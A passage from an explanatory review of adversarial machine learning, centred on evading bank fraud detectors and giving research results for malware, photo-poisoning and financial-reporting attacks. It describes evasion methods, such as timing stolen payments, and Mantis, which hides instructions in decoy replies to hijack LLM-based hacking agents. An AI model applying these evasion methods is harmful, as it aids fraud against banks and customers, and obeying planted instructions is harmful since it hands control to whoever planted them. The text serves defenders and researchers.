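A model that consists of one number makes this easier to see. Say the bank estimates the average of some feature in fraudulent payments, measured so that it can be negative. With squared error as the loss, the best estimate is the average itself, and γ/β is 1. Suppose that the average is 1 when the bank's estimate is 0, and that it shifts by e for each unit of the estimate. Retraining then gives

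next = 1 + e × current

A negative e means that thieves move away from what the bank expects. With e = −0.5 and a start at 0, the estimates run 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.6875 and settle near 0.67. With e = −1.2, they run 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49, 1.59, and the swings keep growing. Thieves react in the same direction in both cases, but retraining makes things worse when the reaction is stronger.

Real fraud detectors don't fully meet these conditions. A payment either passes or is blocked, so the bank's loss jumps by the payment's full amount when the constant crosses a certain value, and a loss that jumps has no well-defined β. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that the data often jump too when decisions depend on a threshold, and gives an example with no stable model. The bank that kept switching between −5 and −4 had the same problem.

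### Stable but bad

Even when retraining settles on a model, that model may be poor. Suppose a model θ has the loss θ²/2 − θz, where lower is better, and the data respond so that z = 0.8θ. At θ = 1, z is 0.8 and the loss is −0.30. Retraining on those data chooses θ = 0.8, which lowers the loss to −0.32. But once the new model is in use, z falls to 0.64 and the loss rises to −0.19. The next round moves θ to 0.64, and the loss rises to −0.12 after the data respond. As the rounds continue, θ approaches 0, where retraining would no longer change the model even though its loss of 0 is the worst possible in this example.

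The condition for convergence holds here, since ε is 0.8 and γ/β is 1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that in problems of this type, retraining leads to the worst model whenever ε is between half of γ/β and γ/β, and that the gap between the stable model and the best one can be arbitrarily large. *Performative Prediction*, however, proves that stable and optimal models lie close together under further conditions, which in effect require that the data respond weakly to the model and that the loss not depend too heavily on the data.

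When retraining no longer changes a bank's fraud detector from month to month, the detector suits the fraud the bank currently sees, but a different model might have led to less fraud.

### Anticipating card fraud

In *Adversarial Learning in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Frankie Zeager, Aksheetha Sridhar, Nathan Fogal and colleagues tried to anticipate fraudsters' next strategy, using real card transactions. According to the University of Virginia School of Data Science, where Zeager, Sridhar and Fogal were students, the team fitted a logistic regression and looked for the strategy that would get the most fraudulent transactions past it. They then assumed that fraudsters would adopt this strategy, and adapted the classifier to catch the resulting transactions.

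Mead and colleagues, who continued the work, reported that classifiers retrained in this way did better than static ones. But a static classifier is a weak baseline, since almost all banks refit their detectors from time to time. A comparison with a classifier refitted on recent fraud would be more useful, because it would show how much the anticipation itself contributed.

The simulated fraudsters also did what the defenders expected, as Dalvi and colleagues' spammer had. Real fraudsters may prefer a less effective but cheaper strategy, or find one the defenders did not anticipate. A harder test would give the retrained classifier to a separate team and let them choose the attacks.

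## The same methods in attack tools and defence tools

A fraudster, a team that a bank pays to attack its own detector, and the training loop that hardens the detector all search for the permitted change δ that maximises the detector's loss, ℓ(f(x + δ), y). The fraudster uses this change to evade the detector, the team reports it to the bank, and the training loop trains the detector on it.

### One search, three uses

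In the invented payment example, the detector has its original constant of −5, and a thief can cut the 8,000-euro payment by up to 3,500 euros. The worst change for the detector is the full cut, to 4,500 euros, which scores −0.2. The thief sends that payment, or one closer to 5,000 euros to give up as little as possible. The tester counts the altered payment as one more theft that the detector would miss. The trainer labels it as fraudulent and changes the weights.

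The thief and the trainer do mostly the same arithmetic. A common loss for a fraudulent payment is log(1 + e^(−score)), whose slope at a score of −0.2 is about −0.55. To find out how to change the payment, the thief multiplies this slope by the weight on the amount, 0.4, and gets −0.22, so lowering the amount would raise the loss. To find out how to change the weight, the trainer multiplies the same slope by the amount, 4.5, and gets about −2.5, so raising the weight would reduce the loss.

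A thief who fails to find a payment that evades the detector loses some time or one stolen card. A tester whose search fails reports that the detector is safer than it is, as the designers of thermometer encoding did. A trainer whose search fails hardens the detector against the wrong payments. The trainer also has to repeat the search for every batch of examples, which is why Mądry and colleagues used fewer attack steps in training than in testing.

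### Toolkits and a catalogue

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a free Python library that implements these calculations. Given a trained model and some data, it can poison training data, copy the model through queries, infer private facts about the training data, or compute inputs that evade the model. It also contains defences and ways to certify a model. It supports tabular data and the popular decision-tree libraries, so it suits the kinds of model that banks use. In *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, Cankurt counted more than 55 attacks and 30 defences as of March 2026.

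IBM started ART and later donated it to the Linux Foundation's AI and data branch. The foundation maintains it, according to the documentation of HEART, a selection of ART's tools for testing models at the US Department of Defense. But IBM Research, in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, says its own team leads the development. Work may have slowed. Cankurt lists a release from July 2025, and when OpenTrain, an index of research code, checked in June 2026, the last change was from December 2025.

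In May 2021 Microsoft released Counterfit, a tool that runs automated attacks that try to evade or steal a model, and logs the results (Redmondmag, *Microsoft Releases Open Source 'Counterfit' Tool for Attacking AI Systems*, 2021). Microsoft had built it for its red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. By February 2024 the company had moved on to a new toolkit, PyRIT, for generative AI. Microsoft (2024) explained that Counterfit was still useful for traditional machine learning but did not meet its needs for generative systems. PyRIT therefore doesn't replace Counterfit for someone testing a fraud detector.

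MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue rather than a software tool. It lists attackers' aims ("tactics"), the methods they use ("techniques"), countermeasures and case studies. The September 2025 edition has 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). EC-Council, a cybersecurity training body, has since reported 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that new editions now appear monthly and that coverage of language models and AI agents has expanded. Five banks were among the 16 organisations that contributed.

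Since September 2025 the catalogue has also graded the evidence for each technique. A technique graded "feasible", for example, has worked in research. The grades partly address the complaint that academics carried out some of the attacks the catalogue lists as real-world. MITRE has a separate catalogue for fraud, the Fight Fraud Framework, which CTID's *Blog Posts* describe as a model of fraudsters' tactics and techniques.

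### Generators that learn to evade

Most attacks in ART run a new search for each input. A learned generator does its searching during training and can then alter new inputs quickly. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) describes one called MalGAN. It takes 160 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a program calls a particular system function, and changes some from no to yes. It never changes a yes to a no, because removing a function call might stop the program from working. A surrogate model learns to imitate the target detector's answers and provides the gradients for training the generator.

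Before the attack, a random forest (a detector that combines many decision trees) caught 95% of malware in the test set. It caught 0.2% of the versions altered by MalGAN, or 0.8% when the generator and the detector had learned from separate data. Hu and Tan then retrained the detector on the altered malware, and it caught every sample. They retrained MalGAN, and detection fell to zero within one pass through the training data. They repeated the cycle ten times with the same result.

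Hu and Tan's MalGAN experiment took place entirely in feature space, which limits what it appears to show about the failure of retraining alone. Work before *Phantomware* often stopped there too. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) points out that Hu and Tan gave no method for turning the altered feature lists back into programs. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) calls it unrealistic to assume that the attacker has full access to the detector's features. *Mal-D2GAN* (2025), a later version with an additional detector, still alters lists of features. Hu and Tan also did not test an obvious defence. Because MalGAN can only add features, it could not fool a detector whose score never falls when a feature is added. Such a detector would have to ignore all signs that a program is harmless, and would probably raise more false alarms.

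In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) trained a program to change real Windows files so that they got past a malware detector. The program learned by trial and error, using only the detector's verdict. It could make up to ten changes per file, all meant to leave the file's behaviour intact. They compared it with a program that chose the same kinds of change at random, using up to 200 new files of each type.

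| Malware | Evasion by the trained program | Evasion by random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed collection | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut, a virus family | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox, a family of adware | 19% | 18% |

Nearly all of the success came from having a set of changes to try, and learning added very little. Even the three-point gap for ransomware is at most six files, which could be chance.

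Anderson and colleagues also used their attack tool for defence, adding 1,543 evasive ransomware files to the detector's training data. The evasion rate on new ransomware fell from 12% to 8%. However, they did not retrain the attack program against the new detector, and Hu and Tan's result suggests that this matters a great deal. Anderson and colleagues also found that only eight of the ten altered files they checked still ran properly. Their editing software left recognisable traces in the files, so a retrained detector might learn to spot those traces instead of the malware. They warned that defenders could poison their own training data this way.

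*Phantomware* (October 2026) makes the broader criticism that researchers have judged these generators almost entirely by how well they evade detectors, and have rarely checked whether the output improves a detector. The few who did check often used the same attack for training and testing. Instead of generating programs, *Phantomware* generates points in the detector's internal representation by moving harmless examples in the direction that separates them from a malware family. One known malware sample is enough to start. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues for staying with real files, because only they show the actual level of threat. That is surely right for measurement, but artificial points have an advantage for training, because a criminal who obtained them could not run them.

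### Poisoning for protection

People who post photos online can use poisoning against companies that collect them for facial recognition. Fawkes, a free program, makes small changes to a person's photos before they are posted. A model trained on the changed photos learns false features for that person, so it fails to recognise the person in ordinary pictures. Here the person posting the photos is the poisoner, and the company is defending its classifier. *Fawkes* (2020) claimed at least 95% protection, and complete success against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++.

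*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested Fawkes and LowKey, a similar tool, on photos of celebrities. An ordinary model failed to recognise people protected by the tools 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people. The researchers then ran the publicly available tools on other people's photos and trained the model to treat the altered and original versions alike. After this, protected people were no harder to recognise than anyone else. The researchers also trained a classifier that detected altered photos with 99.8% precision and recall, so a company could discard them.

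A company could defeat the tools without studying them. Fawkes's first version failed against every model except the one its designers had used as a surrogate. The second version, from April 2021, always fooled its new surrogate but failed against MagFace, a face-recognition model published a month earlier. Upgrading didn't help people who had already used the first version. When half of a person's photos had the old protection and half had the new, a model that the new version could normally fool misidentified the person only 6% of the time.

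Radiya-Dixit and colleagues explain this by the order of moves, which favours whichever side goes last. Nobody can change a photo that a company has already copied, but the company can keep trying new models on it for years. In evasion the thief moves last, because a bank has to deploy its detector before the thief chooses a payment. The tests simplified the company's job, since the photos came from tidy research collections and only one person at a time used protection. But they also assumed that every photo of that person was protected, and a single unprotected photo made the protection much weaker.

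Artists have had much the same experience with Glaze, which alters images so that image generators can't easily copy an artist's style. According to *Glaze* (2023), its developers told users it was not a permanent solution. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) found that Glaze 2.0 made more visible changes than the previous version but gave no better protection against a determined copier. A related tool, NightShade, alters images in a way that is meant to corrupt models that train on them. In *LightShed* (2025), Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues built a system that removes these changes, and the University of Cambridge reports that it recognised NightShade images with 99.98% accuracy. By then, people had downloaded Glaze and NightShade more than 8.8 million times, according to the LightShed project's website. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image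 Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) repeats the underlying problem that the person protecting an image gets only one chance.

### Marks, decoys and traps

A backdoor can serve as proof of ownership. In 2018 Yossi Adi and colleagues trained image classifiers to give prearranged labels to a set of unrelated pictures. An owner who suspects that a model is a stolen copy can test it on those pictures, because an independently trained model would be very unlikely to give the same labels. But in 2021 Nils Lukas and colleagues tested a range of ownership marks for image classifiers and found none that was robust in practice.

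In 2020, Shawn Shan and colleagues planted weaknesses in a classifier as decoys, so that gradient attacks would converge on them and produce inputs the defender could recognise. Nicholas Carlini broke the basic version the same year, reducing its detection rate to zero. Shan's group then changed the design, an option that someone who has already posted a photo does not have.

A newer kind of trap targets attackers who use language models to break into computers. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, which sets up deliberately vulnerable decoy services and hides instructions in their replies to automated attackers. The attacker's model may follow these instructions and waste its effort, or even give Mantis access to the attacker's own machine. Mantis worked more than 95% of the time in the paper's experiments. However, it is open source,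 so people who build attack programs can now prepare for it, and the 2024 result is weak evidence of how well it would work against current programs. Breaking into the attacker's machine is also risky because that machine may belong to another victim.

### Who gains from publication

IBM Research, in *A Unified Framework for Generative AI Safety*, makes the usual argument for publishing attacks, that defenders need them to test their defences. The history of image defences supports this, since most of those that were broken had looked sound until someone outside their development team attacked them. The opposing argument is that an attacker needs only one success, while a defender has to cover every case. Hu and Tan argued similarly that antivirus companies could hardly keep up with a generator that is retrained as soon as they release an update.

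Whether one success is enough for an attacker depends on the consequences of failure. Suppose a detector misses 1% of attempts, independently of one another. A spammer who can make 100 attempts without being blocked has a 63% chance that at least one gets through, while a thief whose card stops working after the first refusal has a 1% chance. The defender can even have the advantage when an attack has several stages. If a theft has to pass four independent checks, and each misses half of all thefts, only about 6% get past all four, because the bank needs just one check to work. Publishing a method that beats all four checks at once can weaken this protection.

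It also matters whether the defender can still act. Nasr and colleagues' attack on the file sorter in Gmail led Google to deploy a new defence, but no similar repair can protect photos that are already online. Publishing an attack can still stop other people from relying on a tool that doesn't protect them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think some people had posted photos only because they trusted such a tool.

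Researchers differ on how to release their code. Anderson and colleagues and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues published theirs, while Pierazzi and colleagues keep theirs in a private repository and share it with researchers who ask. *GLEAN* (2024) describes a way to remove Glaze's protection, but its code was to stay unpublished until the Glaze team responded, and the team had not answered several messages. Withholding code makes sense if building a working tool is most of the work in an attack, as Konstantin Berlin of Sophos argued.

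AI agents are making attacks easier to implement, as AutoAdvExBench showed in 2025 for attacks on image defences. Someone with a capable agent may soon be able to rebuild an attack from its description alone. There is also evidence that attackers use AI in ordinary break-ins. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 edition of MITRE's general catalogue of computer attacks added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. This makes it harder to assume that criminals won't use AI to defeat classifiers, although the case doesn't show them doing so.

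Defenders can use the same agents. A bank has its detector's code and data and can run a million simulated thefts without losing money or alerting anyone, whereas a thief has to test on the live system or on a surrogate. For fraud detection, publishing general attack methods therefore probably helps banks more than thieves, provided that banks run the tests and can change their detectors quickly. This conclusion doesn't extend to publishing a particular bank's weights, because the Gmail study showed that attacks work much better with the exact weights than with a single surrogate.

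## Evasion of fraud detectors

Researchers have attacked far fewer fraud detectors than image classifiers or malware scanners, partly because banks keep their payment data confidential. The detectors in the published experiments are more realistic than the invented three-feature one, because they use dozens of features and a thief directly controls very few of them.

### What a payment detector reads

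The raw record of a bank transfer contains a customer number, an amount, a time, the recipient's account number and country, and the IP address of the connection. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini et al., 2020) uses about a million such records from a banking group. A single record is hard to judge, because 2,000 euros is routine for one customer and alarming for another. The bank's software therefore combines each payment with the customer's earlier ones to compute aggregated features, such as the number of payments in the past hour or the total sent in the past 30 days. In one of the paper's three feature sets, only the amount comes directly from the payment, and the other 26 features depend on the customer's history.

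Card companies also aggregate transactions by terminal, the device or web page that takes the payment. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the average number of frauds at a terminal over the past few days, which neither customers nor thieves normally know.

The classifier is often a collection of decision trees, such as a random forest or XGBoost, which builds its trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. These models do well on tables that mix different types of data. Banks usually combine them with hand-written rules.

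Frauds typically make up between 0.1% and 1% of a bank's payments, so accuracy is a poor measure. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Researchers use precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall, the share of frauds that the detector flags. A lower threshold for flagging payments usually raises recall and lowers precision. PR-AUC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, measures how well the detector ranks frauds above legitimate payments. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of frauds in the data.

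Staffing limits how many payments a bank can examine. Carminati and colleagues assumed that analysts could inspect about 1% of a month's payments, so they ranked payments by score and flagged the top 1%. A thief therefore only has to keep a payment out of that top 1%, even if it doesn't resemble an ordinary customer's. The thief also gets unreliable feedback, because an investigator can still review an accepted payment and block the card.

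### Choosing only the amount and the time

In the attack that Carminati and colleagues studied, the thief has taken over a customer's online banking through malware or phishing. The money has to go to an accomplice's account, which the customer has never paid before, and the IP address depends on how the thief connects. The thief can therefore choose only the amount and the time.

Suppose the customer has already paid 100 and 200 euros today, and the thief now sends 2,700. The day's count becomes 3, the total 3,000 and the average 1,000. An attack in feature space might lower the average to 500 and leave the other two features alone, but no three payments total 3,000 euros and average 500. The thief could send less, which would lower both the total and the average, or wait until tomorrow, which would cut the count to 1 but raise the average to 2,700. Either choice changes several features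 at once, and some of those changes may make the detector more likely to flag the payment.

Carminati and colleagues also tested standard attacks, assuming that someone inside the bank could write the aggregated features directly. Two of the three attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time against the neural network used to create them. Only 16.1% of the altered frauds also fooled a random forest trained on the same payments and features. The third attack did worse on both models.

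Their own attack searches over real payments instead:

1. Train a surrogate model, a random forest, on a set of bank payments that includes frauds.
2. Collect the victim's payments from the past month, about 18 on average.
3. Choose an amount and list possible times. The useful times are just after one of the victim's payments, and just after that payment drops out of a window of an hour, a day, a week or a month, because the counts and totals change only then.
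4. Compute the features that each candidate payment would have, and send it only if the surrogate accepts it.

### Stealing from a simulated bank

The payments came from the same bank in two periods, 2012–13 and 2014–15. The researchers had removed all frauds from the data, so they worked with bank staff to add artificial ones, which made up about 1% of the total. Some imitated a thief who logs in with stolen credentials, and others imitated malware that hijacks the customer's session. They trained the detectors on payments from October 2014 to January 2015 and attacked them in February.

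They tried three plans: 20 payments of 2,500 euros from each of 80 victims, ten of 10,000 euros from each of 160, and five of 15,000 euros from each of 320. They repeated every experiment ten times with different victims. The ranges below cover the three plans and give the share of sent payments that passed the detector.

| Attacker | Data for the surrogate | Features in the surrogate | Evasion of random forest | Evasion of neural network |
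|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Payments from 2012–13 | Attacker's own choice | 60–63% | 85–89% |
| Black-box with data | The detector's training data | Attacker's own choice | 57–59% | 87–89% |
| Grey-box | Payments from 2012–13 | Same as the detector's | 52–65% | 85–93% |
| White-box | The detector's training data | Same as the detector's | 100% | 100% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 60% to 100%, but six results in its full table are lower. The lowest is 45%, for payments of 2,500 euros against a system that learns from analysts' feedback.

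Knowing either the training data or the features made little difference, perhaps partly because the black-box attacker already knew a great deal. They had the victim's recent payments and an older dataset from the same bank, and their surrogate was trained on artificial frauds built to the same pattern as the detector's. An attacker with another bank's data might do much worse. The white-box result of 100% follows from the set-up, because an attacker with an exact copy of the detector sends only payments that the copy accepts.

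Detectors differed more than attackers did. These are the results for the plan with five payments of 15,000 euros, which aimed to steal 24 million euros in total:

| Detector | Frauds missed in ordinary testing | Black-box frauds missed | Victims with at least one fraud flagged, black-box | Stolen, black-box | Stolen, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 62% | 68% | €8.1m | €7.7m |
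| XGBoost | 6.4% | 87% | 26% | €13.4m | €17.6m |
| Learns from analysts' feedback | 10.3% | 84% | 36% | €11.8m | €6.6m |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 88% | 22% | €14.0m | €18.2m |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 98% | 5% | €16.2m | €23.2m |
| BankSealer | 88.5% | 75% | 26% | €11.7m | €5.3m |

The column for ordinary testing matters because some of these detectors were poor to begin with. BankSealer, which the bank was using, missed most frauds even when nobody was trying to evade it, although its accuracy was 98.4%. The researchers had kept the bank analysts' settings, which mainly marked transactions from foreign countries as suspicious. The attack did far more damage to XGBoost, which went from missing about one fraud in 16 to missing seven in eight. The comparison is rough because the fraud amounts in ordinary testing differed from those in the attack.

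Full knowledge of the detector kept the white-box attacker from being caught, but this attacker stole less than the black-box attacker from three of the six detectors. Against the random forest, the white-box attacker had an exact copy of the model and sent only 32% of the planned payments, while the black-box attacker sent 70%.

A high evasion rate doesn't necessarily mean a large loss. When the black-box attacker sent 2,500-euro payments past the system that learns from analysts, 54% got through. But the system flagged at least one payment from every victim, and the attacker stole about 340,000 euros of the 4 million wanted. Carminati and colleagues conclude that their attack is risky for the attacker when the detector is a random forest. They note that real banks, which have more data and retrain regularly, may do better than their simulated one.

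### Attackers without the victim's history

This attack needs malware or stolen credentials to see the victim's past payments, and a bank dataset, which is hard to get. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that needs neither. The simulated thief has a supply of stolen cards but doesn't know how the owners used them. The thief controls some features, knows but can't change others, such as the card number, and can't see the rest.

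The attack program chooses values for the features it controls, submits the payment and receives only the detector's decision to accept or reject it. It then shifts its choices towards values that have been accepted. Because every test is also an attempted theft, the program has to balance trying new values against repeating those that have worked.

In one experiment on artificial card payments, a program learned to evade fraud detectors without being able to see or change any feature based on the history of the card or the terminal. Over its first 4,000 attempts, it got 97% of payments past a neural network but only 28% past a random forest, although the two detectors had similar recall in ordinary testing (81% and 82%). The random forest would have missed about 18% of unaltered frauds, so learning raised the program's success rate against it by only about ten percentage points.

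The history features had protected the random forest. When the program could also control the features based on the terminal's history, its success rate against the forest rose to 74%. Few card thieves have that control, though a dishonest shopkeeper might have some of it.

Theft is easier in the experiment than in reality, because the detector never changes during the 4,000 attempts and the program always learns immediately whether a theft worked. But a thief may need fewer than 4,000 attempts against a weak detector, since 80% of the first 300 payments got past the neural network.

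In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues altered 44 fraudulent transactions until their own surrogate model accepted them, then submitted them to a fraud detection system in actual use. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted six (13.6%) without human review. With so few transactions, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. The researchers kept all details of the system confidential.

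The same researchers reported 100% success on a public set of 1,000 German loan applications. They treated rejected applications as frauds and attacked an XGBoost model with three algorithms from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. At first none of the attacks worked, because the algorithms stopped as soon as the risk score fell below 0.5, the usual cut-off for image classifiers, while this model flagged anything above 0.192. The attacks succeeded once the researchers corrected the cut-off.

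The attacks still succeeded when the researchers allowed only valid values and fixed four of the 20 fields, including age and credit history. The algorithms were designed to keep changes small but had no fixed perturbation budget, so a perfect score is less impressive than it would be with one. In one case, changing the status of the applicant's current account was enough to get the loan approved, though a lender might well be able to check that status. The live test is a better guide to what an outsider could do, because the attacker had to evade a model other than the surrogate.

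### Changes that no thief can make

Many fraud experiments use a public dataset of 284,807 European card payments from two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. To protect customers, its publishers replaced everything except the time and the amount with 28 anonymous numbers, each a mixture of the original features.

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, trained a logistic regression on this dataset and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. The model's recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56 when the attack moved every feature by 2.2. In the paper's example, the amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53 and the payment took place 2.2 seconds later. A thief could easily arrange both. But the attack also changed the 28 anonymous features, and a thief can't set any of them directly. Like other attacks on feature vectors alone, this one shows only that evasion may be possible.

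Of the 36 altered frauds that evaded the logistic regression, 34 (94%) also evaded a random forest. This transfer rate is far above the 16.1% that Carminati and colleagues found with standard attacks, but it has the same limitation.

Recall of 0.56 is not a worst case either. It stayed there however much further the attack moved the features, which Athalye and colleagues list as a warning sign of hidden gradients. Rounding could be responsible, because when a model is almost certain that a payment is fraudulent, the computed gradient can round to zero, and the attack then leaves that payment unchanged.

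### Accounts that have to balance

A company that falsifies its annual report has much more control than a card thief, because it writes the raw data itself. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025) worked with accountants and a lawyer to study such a company in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*. The company wants to report higher earnings per share while lowering its M-score, a widely used measure of how likely a firm is to have manipulated its earnings. The M-score is a weighted sum of eight accounting ratios with published weights. A score above −1.78 suggests manipulation.

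The two goals conflict. Suppose a company had sales of $100 million both last year and this year, and customers owed it $10 million at the end of each year. If it adds $10 million in invented, unpaid sales to this year's accounts, sales rise to $110 million and unpaid bills to $20 million. One ratio in the M-score compares unpaid bills as a share of sales with last year's share, and it rises from 1 to 1.82. The sales growth ratio rises from 1 to 1.1. With weights of 0.92 and 0.892, these two changes add about 0.84 to the score. Ignoring changes in the other ratios, this would raise a score of −2.5 to about −1.66, which is above the cutoff.

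Accounts also have to balance, so the attack can use only combinations of changes that an accountant could enter. For example, it can move a cost from one category to another, or record maintenance as the purchase of new equipment. At each step, the search gives most of the weight to whichever goal is further from being met.

Raff and colleagues tested the attack on 979 annual reports from 402 companies with confirmed fraud. It achieved both goals in 49% to 66% of cases, depending on how much each entry could change. The best of the simpler attacks succeeded in 13%. Raff and colleagues consider the accounting ratios fairly robust compared with image classifiers, and attribute this to the small number of ratios. However, they counted any reduction in the M-score as a success, even if the company stayed above the warning line, so the share of companies that could avoid suspicion may be lower.

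### Filtering attacks or constraining them

The loan and accounting experiments built the rules of valid data into the attack. Another common approach is to run the attack without those rules and discard invalid results afterwards. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, August 2026) compared the two approaches. Huaming Chen of the University of Sydney worked on both *FraudBench* and *Foe for Fraud*.

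FraudBench uses four public datasets: the anonymised card data, online payments from IEEE-CIS, simulated card payments from Sparkov, and loans from the American lender Lending Club, where the task is to predict default. For their main comparison, Zeng and colleagues attacked a small neural network with a form of projected gradient descent that could change numerical features by up to a tenth of a standard deviation.

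Validity matters in the Lending Club data because the instalment depends on the loan amount. A borrower who takes out 10,000 dollars for 36 months at 1% a month repays 332.14 dollars each month. If an attack cuts the loan to 9,000 dollars but leaves the instalment unchanged, the two figures are inconsistent, and the lender can reject the record without a classifier. A valid attack recalculates the instalment after every step, which gives 298.93 dollars for the smaller loan.

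Zeng and colleagues then limited which features the attacker could change. A borrower can misstate income or the purpose of a loan but can't edit a credit bureau's records, so the attack can't change features drawn from those records. The table gives the number of changed predictions that came from valid records, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Invalid records removed afterwards | Validity enforced during the attack | Validity and capability enforced |
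|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The anonymised card data are missing from the table because nobody can write validity rules for features without a known meaning.

When the attack on the loan model was made to follow the rules for valid records, it changed about a tenth of all predictions in the test set. The model's PR-AUC fell from 0.308 to 0.105, which is about the lowest possible value when a fifth of borrowers default. Nearly every bad loan now ranked below nearly every good one. Testing the model by running the attack without those rules and filtering out the invalid records would have made it look almost impossible to fool, because the attack's changes went into records that were then discarded.

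Restricting the attacker more tightly increased the number of successes on the loan data but barely affected the total number of changed predictions. In the version that enforced only validity, 73.2% of the changed predictions came from valid records, so the total was about 2,830. That version corrected the instalment but could still break other rules, for instance by giving a borrower more open accounts than accounts in total. Freezing the features that borrowers can't change probably prevented these errors without making the model any harder to fool.

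On IEEE-CIS, the same kind of restriction eliminated nearly all successful attacks. The model depended heavily on features that the payment company computes internally, and its PR-AUC fell only slightly under attack, from 0.433 to 0.412.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Under its definition, FraudBench counts every prediction that changes, including a good loan that the model now labels as bad, which no dishonest borrower wants. The 2,832.3 is therefore not a count of bad loans that got approved.

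The benchmark may also underestimate card thieves. It treats each feature as either free to change or fixed, but the thief in Carminati and colleagues' experiments, who couldn't edit the number of payments in the past day, could lower it by waiting. FraudBench also represents each category by a 1 among zeros and restores the largest value to 1 after every step. With a budget of 0.1, the original category always stays the largest, so the attacker can never switch to a different type of shop, which a thief with a stolen card can do easily.

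Zeng and colleagues tested decision trees, which many banks prefer, less thoroughly. Gradient attacks don't work on trees, so the researchers used Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs, and filtered out invalid results afterwards. On IEEE-CIS, XGBoost was the weakest of three models before filtering and the strongest after it. A bank's choice of model could therefore depend on whether it filtered the results.

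Square Attack can also miss weaknesses. On the anonymised card data, XGBoost's PR-AUC was 0.774 under this attack but 0.002 under HopSkipJump, another black-box method. Results for that dataset are unstable because Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of the data and set aside a fifth of that for testing, which left only about ten frauds in the test set.

### Defences that pass their own test

Zeng and colleagues compared three defences: adversarial training, clipping numerical values more than three standard deviations from the mean, and replacing the neural network with an ensemble that averaged the network's prediction with those of XGBoost and a logistic regression. The scores are PR-AUC. The attack had to satisfy both validity and capability constraints on the first three datasets, but had no such restrictions on the anonymised card data.

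| Dataset | No defence, no attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| Anonymised card data | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

All columns after the first show results under attack. Clipping didn't help on any dataset, which makes sense because changes of a tenth of a standard deviation rarely produce extreme values. The ensemble did best on the anonymised data and very badly on two of the other datasets, so combining models is not a reliable defence.

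On the loan data, the adversarially trained network scored slightly higher under attack than the ordinary network did without one. But Zeng and colleagues trained it on examples from the same gradient attack, with the same perturbation budget, that they used to test it. The good score may mean that the network learned to rely on better features, or that this particular attack no longer works well on it. Testing with an adaptive attack, a larger budget or a black-box method could distinguish these explanations. Without such a test, the score of 0.316 is evidence of protection against only one attack at one strength.

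The budget has no clear meaning for a bank. A change of a tenth of a standard deviation might be trivial for one feature and expensive for another. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future tests measure the attacker's costs in money.

### The overlap that decides vulnerability

Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference between their loan and payment results to the degree of overlap between the features an attacker can change and those the model relies on. The overlap was large for the loan model and small for the IEEE-CIS model. This explanation also fits the FRAUD-RLA experiment, where the random forest withstood the attack until the thief gained control of the terminal's history.

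An attacker's control over the features explains more than the number of features does. Raff and colleagues may be right that having few ratios limits what a dishonest company can do, but the hypothetical payment detector has only three features, and a thief can manipulate all of them.

To determine the overlap, a bank has to attack the trained model, once with a group of features frozen and once with that group free to change, and compare the losses. The attack should start from raw payments, as in Melo and colleagues' training method. Listing the features a thief could change isn't enough, because the list doesn't show how the model uses them. In the FRAUD-RLA experiment, the neural network and the random forest received the same features and caught almost the same share of ordinary frauds, but the thief got past the neural network far more often, evidently because the two models had learned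 to use the features differently.

Feature design can reduce the overlap. A terminal's recent fraud rate, for instance, helps identify suspicious payments, and someone who has merely stolen a card can't lower it. But the bank can compute that rate only from frauds it has already confirmed, and a victim may take weeks to report one.

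## Fraud detectors that learn from their own decisions

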